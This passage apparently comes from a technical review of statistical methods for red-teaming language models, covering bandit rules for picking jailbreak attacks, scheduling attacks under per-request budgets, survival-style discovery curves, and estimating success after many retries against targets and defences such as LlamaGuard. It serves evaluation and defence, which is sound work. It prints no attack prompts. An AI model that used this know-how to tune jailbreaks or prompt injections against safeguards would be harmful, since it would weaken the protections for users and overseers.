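A simpler plan would use the same number of queries. An auditor could run all 70 attacks on 129 requests, which takes 9,030 queries, and keep the most successful attack. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could lead the auditor to choose a weak attack. They constructed an order in which the attack that did best on the first 129 requests worked on only 5.1% of test requests, while Thompson sampling, given the same order, reached 67.2%. An auditor can prevent this by shuffling the requests. With 129 random requests, the standard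 deviation of each observed rate is at most 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out an attack that works 5% of the time.

The paper does not test a method designed for best-arm identification. Sequential Halving, one such method, would divide 9,036 queries among seven rounds and give the two finalists about 1,600 queries each.

### Learning first and applying later

Shukla and colleagues compare their learn-then-apply setting to best-arm identification because successes during the learning phase don't count. They measure how far the system's success rate on the test requests falls below the rate of the attack that did best in the learning phase, which is close to simple regret. However, the system keeps drawing attacks at random from what it has learned instead of choosing a single best one, so weaker attacks still get some of the test requests.

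Bubeck and colleagues explain why a rule designed for cumulative regret can work in this setting. If a strategy recommends each arm after n queries with a probability equal to that arm's share of the queries, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by n. For example, if attack A (20%) has had 90% of the queries and attack B (15%) the other 10%, the recommended attack is on average half a percentage point weaker than A. An attacker, or a team collecting harmful outputs to train a filter, would hardly notice the difference.

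The learning phase still has to be long enough. When the researchers skipped it and let the system learn on the 1,239 test requests instead, the rules that receive only one result per request did significantly worse, with fewer than 18 queries per attack to learn from.

### Ten styles and 104 queries

*Red-Bandit* (Christos Ziakas and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) has only ten arms. Each arm is an attack style with its own trained generator, which writes a new attack for every request. A safety classifier scores the target's response, and the bandit uses that score to choose the next style.

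The researchers tested two rules. The ε-greedy rule uses the best style so far for 90% of queries and a random style for the rest. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds an uncertainty bonus, much as UCB-E does.

One of the two test sets has 104 requests. With one attempt per request, the bandit has 104 queries, or about ten per style. With ten attempts per request, it has up to 1,040. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Atoxia is a trained attack generator that does not adapt to its target.

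| Target | Attempts per request | UCB | ε-greedy | Atoxia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 30.8% | 35.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 98.1% | 97.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 24.0% | 31.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 92.2% | 94.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 29.8% | 36.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 93.3% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The researchers also tested three open-weight targets. Atoxia beat both versions of Red-Bandit on five of the six targets with one attempt, but both versions beat every baseline on all six with ten attempts. Results were similar on HarmBench, the other test set. The UCB version beat every baseline on five of six targets with 20 attempts per request, but the ε-greedy version did so on only three with ten attempts.

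The size of UCB's bonus helps explain its poor results with one attempt. After 104 queries split evenly among ten styles, the standard formula with the researchers' setting gives each style a bonus of about 0.95. Success rates can differ by at most 1, so a bonus this large outweighs most differences in results, and UCB samples the styles almost evenly. After 1,040 queries the bonus is about 0.37. The ε-greedy rule starts exploiting sooner, and with one attempt it did better than UCB on five of the six targets.

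It is less clear how much of Red-Bandit's success comes from the bandit. Ziakas and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with one attempt per request. Adding the bandit to an untrained generator raised the success rate from 38.5% to 50.9%. With the trained generators, it raised the rate from 55.8% to 58.7%, a difference of three requests out of 104. They report no such test for ten attempts, where Red-Bandit does best, so its advantage there could come mostly from trying many varied attacks.

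### Reading a target's weak points from the choices

Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the bandit for diagnosis. If it chooses one style far more often than the others, the target may be most vulnerable to that style, and the developer can work on that vulnerability first.

Their own data give reason for caution. In the ten-attempt setting, they report how often each rule chose each style for four targets, and UCB and ε-greedy most often chose the same style on only one, Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-3.5-turbo, UCB chose its favourite style 34.7% of the time, but ε-greedy chose that style only 5.7% of the time. For GPT-4o, ε-greedy chose one style 45.8% of the time, a style UCB chose no more often than any other.

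How often a rule picks a style depends on early luck as well as on the style's strength. Under ε-greedy, a style that does badly at first gets little more than the random choices, about 1% of the queries, which is at most ten queries here. If the style's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten queries has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. One style got 0.2% of the choices against GPT-4o, or at most two queries. A developer would learn more from the number of successes and queries for each style, with a confidence interval for its success rate.

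### Too many arms to try each one

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) describes a system with far more arms than it can test. Each arm combines one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics, and an attacker model turns the combination into an attack. This gives about 672 million arms, but each run has only 10,000 queries, so a run can test at most about one arm in 67,000.

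It therefore uses a contextual bandit to predict how well untested combinations will do. An ordinary bandit learns about each arm separately, but a contextual bandit describes each arm by a list of numbers, called features, and learns how success depends on them. A result for one arm therefore also changes its estimates for similar arms. Each combination has 20 features, ten for the request and ten for the tactic, and texts with similar meanings have similar features.

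For each query, the system picks 500 combinations at random. A small neural network predicts each one's success rate and how uncertain that prediction is. As in Thompson sampling, the system then draws a random score from each prediction and uses the combination with the highest score. It updates the network with the judge's verdict. The system never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so it can't raise its success rate by repeating it.

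Bayesian red teaming, an earlier method from 2023, saves queries by using past results to decide which inputs from a fixed pool to test next. Within a limited query budget, it found a much larger number of varied failures than methods that ignored past results.

Sharing features works only if similar arms have similar success rates. Zymet and colleagues found that the system learned faster with features from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together than with features from a general language model. It also learned faster with ten features per text than with fifty.

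Features were less useful to Shukla and colleagues. Their three contextual rules succeeded on 69.7%, 54.1% and 47.2% of test requests, all below EXP3 and well below Thompson sampling. They are unsure why, but suspect that the features were a poor match for the prediction method. They also had about 129 queries per attack, enough to measure every attack directly, so they had less to gain from features.

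### More successes or more varied ones

Zymet and colleagues ran two versions of their system. The exploring version assigns high uncertainty to its predictions, which makes its choices more random. The exploiting version assigns less uncertainty and returns to combinations that have worked. The table compares both versions with choosing combinations at random. The fourth column counts the different requests among the successful attacks. The last column gives the average similarity between successful attacks, where a higher number means less variety.

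| Target | Choice of combinations | Success rate | Different requests | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 0.271 |
| Mistral-7B | exploring | 36.3% | 3,021 | 0.270 |
| Mistral-7B | exploiting | 56.7% | 2,613 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B | random | 8.8% | 864 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3-70B | exploring | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3-70B | exploiting | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.352 |
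| Llama-3.3-70B | random | 18.3% | 1,763 | 0.266 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | exploring | 24.7% | 2,240 | 0.269 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | exploiting | 55.8% | 1,900 | 0.353 |

Against Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version had 4,500 successes and the exploring version 1,552, but the exploring version succeeded with a greater number of distinct requests. The exploiting version used each successful request about four times on average. Its successful requests also became less varied during the run. Against Mistral-7B, their average similarity rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 in the last group, while the exploring version's stayed near 0.15.

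An auditor who wants to know how widely a target fails should prefer the exploring version, for the same reason that joint reach matters when choosing a regression suite. The exploiting version suits a developer who already knows that a weakness is serious and wants many examples of it.

Combining each request with three tactics instead of one can also increase variety. With this change, the exploiting version had a third fewer successes against Llama-3.3-70B but reached 43% more distinct requests.

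What the system learns on one target also helps it attack others. After learning on Mistral-7B, the exploiting version succeeded 25.4% of the time against Llama-3-70B without further training. This is almost three times the rate of random choice, but well below the 45.0% it reached by learning on Llama-3-70B directly.

The researchers also compared the exploiting version with other systems on HarmBench. Against Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on 93.4% of requests, while the best of the other systems succeeded on 67.2%. But the exploiting version had up to 150 attempts per request, after 10,000 queries of training, and the researchers didn't include random choice in the comparison. If random choice succeeded on 8.8% of attempts for every request, it would fail 150 times in a row on only about one request in a million. Real requests vary in difficulty, so random choice would do worse than that, but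 the result still doesn't show how much the bandit contributed.

### What a regret rule leaves unmeasured

All three systems were built to succeed often. An auditor who uses the same rules to rank attacks will have too little data on the weaker ones. In the long run, a rule that is optimal for regret gives each weaker attack about

log n / d(μ, μ₁)

of n queries, where μ is its success rate, μ₁ is the highest rate and d is the same divergence as before. The table applies this formula to the eight-attack example with 24,000 queries.

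| Attack | True success rate | Regret-minimising rule | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 21,900 | 3,000 |
| B | 0.15 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| C, D | 0.10 | 275 each | 3,000 each |
| E, F | 0.05 | 107 each | 3,000 each |
| G, H | 0.02 | 66 each | 3,000 each |

With so few queries, G would appear stronger than E about 14% of the time, compared with almost never under the even split. Increasing the budget barely helps, because the number of queries G gets grows only logarithmically. With a budget of 240,000 queries, G would get only about 81.

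A UCB rule can even miss the best attack. Bubeck and colleagues proved that its simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of the number of queries n, while splitting the queries evenly makes it shrink exponentially. Their proof uses the chance that the best attack fails every time the auditor tries it. A rule that gives up on A, the best attack, after 20 straight failures will miss it 1.2% of the time. The number of failures a regret-minimizing rule tolerates grows only with log n, so this risk falls slowly as n grows.

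Thompson sampling has the same weakness. As *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) explains, its probability of choosing an attack equals the chance, given the results so far, that the attack is the strongest. Once B has only a 1% chance of being the strongest, it gets about one query in a hundred, so the evidence against it builds up very slowly. Cutting B's chance to a tenth of that then takes roughly ten times as many queries in total, whereas the ideal split for identifying A needs only about 1,300 more queries.

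Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proposed a remedy called top-two Thompson sampling. The auditor runs Thompson sampling until it has picked two different attacks, then flips a coin to decide which of them to query. In the long run, the strongest attack gets half the queries, and the rule divides the other half optimally among its rivals. Russo proved that the chance of error then shrinks exponentially, at a rate at least half the best possible. An even split suits the eight-attack example well because the ideal share for A is 41%. A team that already uses Thompson sampling would need to change only how it chooses each query.

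Top-two sampling still gives the weakest attacks few queries. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) explains that if the auditor wants an accurate success rate for every attack, the best split is in proportion to the standard deviation of each attack's outcomes. For the eight attacks, this gives A 19% of the queries and G and H about 7% each. It lowers the total squared error by only 11% compared with an even split, so an auditor with this aim can split the queries evenly.

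For teams that want both many successes and usable estimates for every attack, Lin and colleagues propose following a regret rule most of the time and exploring with a probability proportional to 1/∛t, where t is the number of queries so far. If that probability is exactly 1/∛t and exploration is spread evenly across attacks, about 1,250 of 24,000 queries go to exploration, or 156 per attack. G would then get about 220 queries instead of 66, and the regret rule would still choose the attack for about 95% of queries.

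## Scheduling thirty attacks with five attempts per request

A regret-minimising rule favours attacks that succeed often across all requests. An auditor may instead want to know on how many requests at least one attack in the library works. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* studies this question with a limit of K attempts per request, where an attempt is one run of one attack. The auditor orders the attacks and tries them on the request one at a time, stopping at the first success or after K attempts. Success@K is the share of requests on which one of those attempts works.

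### Choosing an attack for the requests that remain

If the auditor always starts with attack A, they try the other attacks only on requests where A has failed, so the other attacks' success rates on those requests matter more than their overall rates. In the earlier example with 100 shared requests, D is a better second choice than B, despite its lower ASR, because D works on 9 of the 80 requests where A failed and B works on only 2.

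The order also affects the number of attempts. Trying D before A would reach the same requests but take 190 attempts instead of 180, because D settles fewer requests on the first attempt.

The auditor tries another attack on a request only after the last one fails. If the auditor records only success or failure, fixing the whole order for a request in advance therefore loses nothing. If old results show which attacks worked on which requests, the greedy method for building a regression suite also gives a good order. Choosing a different order for each request may work even better.

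Stopping at the first success distorts each attack's success rate in the log, so an auditor shouldn't report those rates. For example, if the auditor always tries A before B, B succeeds in 2 of its 80 logged attempts, or 2.5%, although its ASR is 15%.

### Four scheduling policies

The researchers compare four ways to order a library of 30 attacks.

Historical sorting ranks the attacks by their past ASR, measured on a separate set of 50 requests. It uses the same order for every request.

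In language-model ranking, GPT-4o orders the attacks for each request. It receives the request, the historical ASRs, and descriptions of the target and of each attack. Its instructions are to prioritize attacks that suit the request and the target, treat historical ASR as secondary evidence, and avoid placing near-duplicate attacks at the top. The instruction about near-duplicates is the only rule in the four policies that directly addresses requests where the earlier attacks fail.

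Thompson sampling here starts from the historical rates instead of flat distributions. Each attack has a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β), and which narrows as α + β grows. For an attack with historical rate p, the starting values are

α = κp + ε and β = κ(1 − p) + ε,

where κ sets the weight of the historical rate and ε keeps both parameters above zero. The researchers use κ = 5 and ε = 1. Before each request, the policy ranks the attacks by their random draws. Each success then adds 1 to that attack's α, and each failure adds 1 to its β.

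Suppose attack X has a historical success rate of 0.60 and attack Y a rate of 0.40. On the first request, X gets the higher draw but fails, and Y then succeeds. On the second request, Y gets the higher draw and succeeds, so the policy doesn't try X on that request.

| | X: α, β | X: mean | Y: α, β | Y: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 3 | 0.57 | 3, 4 | 0.43 |
| After request 1 | 4, 4 | 0.50 | 4, 4 | 0.50 |
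| After request 2 | 4, 4 | 0.50 | 5, 4 | 0.56 |

A single request erases X's lead because κ = 5 gives the historical rate the weight of only five observations, although it comes from 50. If two attacks have historical rates of 92% and 80%, the weaker one gets the higher draw about a third of the time with κ = 5, compared with about 5% of the time with κ = 50. A low κ underuses good historical data, but it lets the policy override bad data quickly.

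The combined rule starts from the language model's ranking and adjusts it with feedback from earlier requests. Each attack's score is

31 − rank + log[(1 + successes) / (1 + failures)].

Moving up one place in the ranking is worth one point. Even 100 successes without a failure add only 4.6 points, so feedback can reorder attacks that are close in the ranking but can't lift one from the bottom to the top. An attack that fails more often than it succeeds loses points while an untried attack keeps its full score, so the rule tries new attacks when those it has already used stop working.

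### Results on three models and three defences

The researchers tested the policies on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, allowing up to five attempts on each of 100 requests that they had not used to calculate the historical rates. Trying all thirty attacks on every request would take 3,000 attempts per target, compared with at most 500 here.

They also protected GPT-5.2 with three defences, one at a time. Backtranslation infers the underlying request from the model's response. SmoothLLM checks whether slightly altered copies of a prompt produce the same behaviour. LlamaGuard classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe.

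The table shows the percentage of requests on which an attack succeeded at the first attempt, then the percentage on which one succeeded within five attempts. The figures for Thompson sampling and the combined rule are averages over five request orders, and both policies start afresh for each order.

| Target | Historical sorting | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
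| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

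Without a defence, the choice of policy makes little difference to Success@5. With only 100 requests, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Thompson sampling does worse than historical sorting on DeepSeek and Gemma, especially at the first attempt. The historical order is good on these targets, so trying other attacks mostly wastes attempts. Thompson sampling also has little feedback to learn from. On DeepSeek, for example, it makes about 122 attempts in total, or about four per attack.

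### When a detector makes the old ranking stale

Adding LlamaGuard cuts the Success@5 of historical sorting from 77% to 19%. The detector blocks many attacks that used to work. It also changes the ranking, so the attack that was historically first drops out of the top ten and the one that was seventh becomes the strongest. Historical sorting reaches 19% within three attempts and gains nothing from the fourth and fifth.

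The researchers also measure how much harder the requests become, using the share of attacks that fail on each one. That share would rise even if the detector weakened every attack in equal proportion, which would leave the historical ranking correct. The changes in rank are therefore better evidence that the historical ranking is outdated.

Thompson sampling raises Success@5 to 25.4%, although its success rate within three attempts is slightly lower than that of historical sorting, at 17.6% against 19%. Language-model ranking reaches 28% without any feedback, and the combined rule reaches 34.6%, recovering about 16 of the 58 points that historical sorting lost. The paper doesn't report a figure for the best possible order, so it's unclear how much more a better scheduler could recover and how much of the loss is due to the detector working as intended.

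Feedback helps more at the first attempt. With Backtranslation, Thompson sampling succeeds at the first attempt on 25.4% of requests, about twice as often as historical sorting, and the combined rule succeeds on 39%.

### Starting without historical rates

An auditor with a new attack library has no historical rates. To simulate this, the researchers removed the rates from all four policies, which reduced historical sorting to a random order. On undefended GPT-5.2, the Success@5 of historical sorting then fell from 77% to 19%, while language-model ranking reached 55%, the combined rule 61% and Thompson sampling 64%.

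The random order is a poor baseline, however. On DeepSeek, it succeeds on 15% of requests at the first attempt and 72% within three. If the researchers had drawn a new random order for each request, every attempt would have had the same 15% chance on average, and three attempts could have reached at most about 45%. They probably shuffled the attacks once and used that order throughout, so the result depends heavily on which attacks came first.

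Thompson sampling handles the missing data best at the first attempt on DeepSeek, where it succeeds on 78% of requests. The combined rule succeeds on 47%, the same as the language-model ranking alone, because its feedback term is too small to correct a badly wrong ranking. A larger weight on feedback might help, but the researchers report only one setting.

### Token costs and the order of requests

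On undefended GPT-5.2, the attacks use an average of 3,535 tokens per request under historical sorting, 2,426 under Thompson sampling and 2,446 under the combined rule. The combined rule uses another 11,885 tokens per request for the language model's ranking, but about 90% of the ranking's input tokens come from a cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the ranking would cost about as much as 2,300 ordinary tokens, nearly doubling the cost per request for a gain of about two points in Success@5 over Thompson sampling. With LlamaGuard the gain is nine points, so the ranking is easier to justify.

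Counting attempts can be misleading because some attacks use more tokens than others. With LlamaGuard, language-model ranking makes fewer attempts than historical sorting, but its attacks use 20,233 tokens per request, compared with 13,321 for historical sorting.

Both policies that learn from feedback also depend on the order of the requests, since early results affect later choices. Across the five orders, Thompson sampling's Success@5 varies by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target and defence, while the combined rule's varies by at most 2. With SmoothLLM, Thompson sampling beats historical sorting by 3.8 points on average but varies by 8, so an auditor who ran it once could easily misjudge which policy is better.

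### When to abandon a request

A limit of five attempts is arbitrary. To choose a better limit, the auditor needs to know the hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt on a request succeeds after all earlier ones have failed.

For historical sorting on undefended GPT-5.2, the published success rates imply a hazard (the chance that an attempt succeeds if all earlier ones failed) of 36% at the first attempt, about 30% at each of the next two and about 14% at each of the last two. An auditor who has plenty of requests and wants as many successes as possible should move on after every failure, because a new request offers a 36% chance. An auditor who must give a verdict on each request should keep trying. With LlamaGuard, the hazard is 3% at the first attempt, about 9% at each of the next two and zero after that, so the auditor should make up to three attempts per request, even if new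 requests are available.

The number of successes at each step is not enough to decide when to stop. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one iterative attack got 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 at the first step. This does not by itself justify stopping early, because the first step would also account for half of all successes if every step succeeded on half of the remaining requests. In that case, the tenth attempt on a request would be as likely to succeed as the first.

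A strict limit can also make a slow attack look weak. *MT-JailBench* (2026) limits multi-turn attacks, which take several turns of conversation, to ten interactions with no restarts, and finds that some depend on a large budget much more than others. An auditor comparing such attacks has to give them all the same limit and report it.

### Counting requests that the auditor abandoned

Suppose an auditor has 100 requests and succeeds on 20 at the first attempt. To save queries, the auditor makes a second attempt on only 40 of the other 80, and succeeds on eight. Statisticians call the 40 requests the auditor didn't retry censored observations, because the auditor knows only that success on each would have taken more than one attempt.

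Counting the abandoned requests as failures gives a success rate of 28% within two attempts, which is too low. Leaving them out gives 28 out of 60, or 47%, which is too high. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses each request for as long as the auditor was testing it. The first attempt failed on 80% of requests, and the second failed on 80% of the 40 that the auditor kept testing. The estimated share on which both attempts fail is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the estimated success rate is 36%. Plotting this rate against the number of attempts gives a discovery curve.

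Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, use discovery curves to study AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. They test 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings, with up to ten attack strategies per wording and up to ten conversational turns per strategy. They stop at the first success and measure time by the number of strategies tried. Every unsuccessful test reaches the same limit of ten strategies, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of tests that have succeeded by each point. The curve would differ from that share only if they had abandoned some tests earlier than others.

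Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery summarises each curve by adding up its values over the ten strategies. The total is 6 if 60% of tests succeed at the first strategy and no more succeed later, but 0.6 if the same 60% succeed only at the tenth. The measure therefore distinguishes targets that reach the same final ASR after different numbers of strategies.

Talokar and colleagues also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed. Cutting the limit from ten strategies to five lowered the average score by about 13% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 7% for the three less resistant models. A low limit therefore understates the risk most for the most resistant models.

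Comparing hazards can also show what makes a target more vulnerable. Talokar and colleagues compared languages within the same harmful task so that differences in task difficulty wouldn't distort the result. The hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times that in English for Gemini 3 Flash, and the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times that in English for Qwen3-Next. Topol (2026) proposes a similar use of survival methods in preliminary work, *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*.

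### Abandoning requests at random

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that abandoned requests are typical of those still unsolved. This assumption fails if the auditor abandons the ones that look hopeless.

Suppose that, of the 80 requests that resisted the first attempt, 40 look promising and have a 30% chance of success on the second, while the other 40 have a 10% chance. Trying all 80 again would give 16 more successes on average, bringing the total success rate to 36%. If the auditor instead continues with only 32 promising requests and eight unpromising ones, the expected successes are 9.6 and 0.8, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is about 41%.

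The auditor can avoid this bias by choosing at random, with known probabilities, which requests to continue. In the example, the auditor continues each promising request with 80% probability and each unpromising one with 20% probability, then divides the successes in each group by its probability. The expected result is 9.6/0.8 + 0.8/0.2 = 16, which is correct. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, lets the auditor spend most queries on promising requests and still estimate the success rate across all requests. But each success on an unpromising request counts as five, so a few lucky results can distort the estimate.

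The weights can become much larger. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many responses a model can produce to a given prompt before one is unsafe. They first consider a naive design that draws each prompt's sampling limit at random, without regard to the prompt. With an average of ten samples per prompt, only about 0.6% of prompts would get a limit of 50 or more, so each result at that length would count about 175 times. Their preferred design sets the limits according to the prompt.

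Feldman and Romano followed with *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (May 2026), which presents DAPRO, a method for allocating a budget dynamically in multi-turn evaluations. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) adapts this line of work to tasks that arrive one at a time. Its method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent needs to complete each task, and is designed so that the bound holds for a target share of tasks, such as 90%.

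In the experiments, PROBE runs each task up to its predicted bound with a known probability and otherwise skips it. It weights the errors it observes by the inverse of that probability. For skipped tasks, it fills in a model's estimate of the chance of an error, then corrects the results from the other tasks so that the average stays right even if the model is wrong. If the bounds fail too often, PROBE raises the later ones.

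Lotan and colleagues prove that PROBE stays within the budget in expectation. They also prove a lower limit on the share of bounds that hold, but this limit can be far below the target. For example, if PROBE runs each task with a probability of at least 10%, then after 1,000 tasks the allowance for chance alone lowers a 90% target to a guarantee of about 65%, at 95% confidence.

PROBE did much better than this in experiments. On 1,000 medical search tasks, with an average budget of 25 interactions per task, close to 90% of its bounds held. Bounds from uncorrected predictions held too rarely, and a simpler weighted method produced bounds that were much too high. Results on software engineering tasks were similar.

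None of these experiments involved jailbreaks, and an upper bound is less useful for a target that usually resists. If more than 10% of requests never succeed, no number of attempts will succeed on 90% of requests. The lower bounds of Davidov and colleagues suit such a target better, because an auditor can still predict how many attempts it will withstand. PROBE's guarantee also applies only to the average over all tasks, so its bounds could be consistently too low for one kind of request, such as cyberattacks, and too high for another.

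## How repeated attempts and judge errors change which attack is best

An attacker who can retry may prefer a different attack from one who gets a single attempt. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts with the same attack succeeds. If attempts are independent and each attempt on request i succeeds with probability p_i, then

ASR@N = 1 − average over requests of (1 − p_i)^N.

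ASR@1 is the ordinary attack success rate, which depends only on the average of the p_i. For larger N, ASR@N also depends on how much the p_i vary across requests.

Suppose a narrow attack succeeds 90% of the time on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while a broad attack succeeds 10% of the time on every request.

| Attempts per request | Narrow attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 10.0% |
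| 2 | 29.7% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 87.8% |

The narrow attack leads the broad one by 17 points at one attempt but trails it by 58 at twenty. The narrow attack is therefore more dangerous if the provider blocks an account after one suspicious message, while the broad attack is more dangerous if attackers can keep retrying.

For a given ASR@1, ASR@N is highest when every request is equally vulnerable. If the narrow attack had a 27% chance of success on every request, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed on 99.8% of requests, instead of 30%. An auditor who knows only ASR@1 can therefore calculate just an upper limit for ASR@20.

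The bandit algorithms still work with ASR@N as the success rate. A pull becomes a block of up to N queries on one request, scored 1 if any of them succeeds. The choice of N changes the gap between attacks, and therefore the number of pulls needed to rank them. Ranking the narrow attack above the broad one 95% of the time takes about 27 requests per attack at one attempt per request, but about 1,340 at three attempts, because the two are then nearly tied. At twenty attempts, a handful of requests is enough to show that the broad attack leads.

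### Rankings that reverse with the budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published attacks under equal limits on the number of calls to the target. Every response the target generated counted as a call, including refusals and warm-up responses. Testing on a request stopped at the first success or after 100 calls. The comparison covered five target models and used 200 requests from one test set and 100 from another, with an automated classifier as judge. The targets ran at temperature zero, so attempts differed only because the attacks changed their prompts.

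On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack TAP, which uses a second model to plan its attempts, succeeded on 60.5% of the 200 requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variants of a prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N had overtaken TAP, 96.0% to 91.5%. If the two sets of results are independent, TAP's early lead is about 3.5 standard deviations and Best-of-N's later lead is about 1.9, so the evidence that TAP falls behind on this target is weaker than the evidence that it starts ahead.

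The averages over all five targets on the 100-request set show the same reversal. This table omits fixed templates because they run out of new prompts after a few calls.

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
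| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM leads at every budget in the table, so an auditor who wants only the strongest attack would choose it at any of them. For an auditor who wants two attacks, the second would be TAP at ten calls and Best-of-N at 100. These rankings are based on averages, and results differ widely between targets. Against GPT-4o on the larger test set, TAP reached 85.0% within 100 calls and Best-of-N reached 54.5%.

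To check that a few unusual requests didn't produce these patterns, He and colleagues redrew the requests at random 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their general shape, although some attacks' intervals overlapped. This check doesn't cover variation from rerunning the attacks or using another judge.

Attacks that make the same number of target calls can still differ in cost, because some also call an attacker model. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of only one target call to succeed on 60% of requests, but it made an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and about seven attacker calls. Which is cheaper depends on the prices of the two models. Among the attacks that used an attacker model, none needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success level.

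Comparing attacks under unequal response limits can be very misleading. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) first allowed a rewriting attack up to 25 responses per request and another attack, DeepInception, only one. Rewriting led by 32 points against the model Vicuna. When they limited both attacks to five responses, rewriting trailed by 50 points. But they also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

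*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) tries to account for the number of attempts in a single score. A success after K extra calls, out of a maximum of N, counts as 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)². On two of three targets, this discount moved PAIR from just ahead of a one-call attack to just behind it. But every PAIR run used its full budget, so each success lost the same 20% and the score could not separate early successes from late ones. On one of those two targets, a penalty of 0.19 instead of 0.2 would have left PAIR ahead. Plotting success against the number of attempts avoids the need to choose an arbitrary penalty.

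Some developers now publish attack success rates at several attempt counts. Anthropic did so in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. According to VentureBeat, one prompt-injection attack (hidden instructions in material the model reads) succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th attempt, so some cases must have been much harder than others or the attempts must have been related. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed all 200 times.

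### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Measuring ASR@1000 directly on 159 requests could take 159,000 queries per attack. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that predicts ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, or 15,900 queries.

Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for ASR@N underestimates the risk, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero and so a zero predicted chance of success at any N. If its true rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but less than a 1% chance that 1,000 do.

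SABER instead assumes that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, the same family that Thompson sampling uses for each attack. It chooses the parameters α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. For large N, the share of requests that resist all N attempts is then approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. This is a power law. After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with success rates below about 1/N, and the share of a Beta distribution that lies below a small value x is proportional to x^α. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the resisting share to 40% of what it was. With α = 0.16, they cut it only to 69%.

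The version that worked best in most tests, the anchored estimator, starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and uses the power law only for the rest of the way:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

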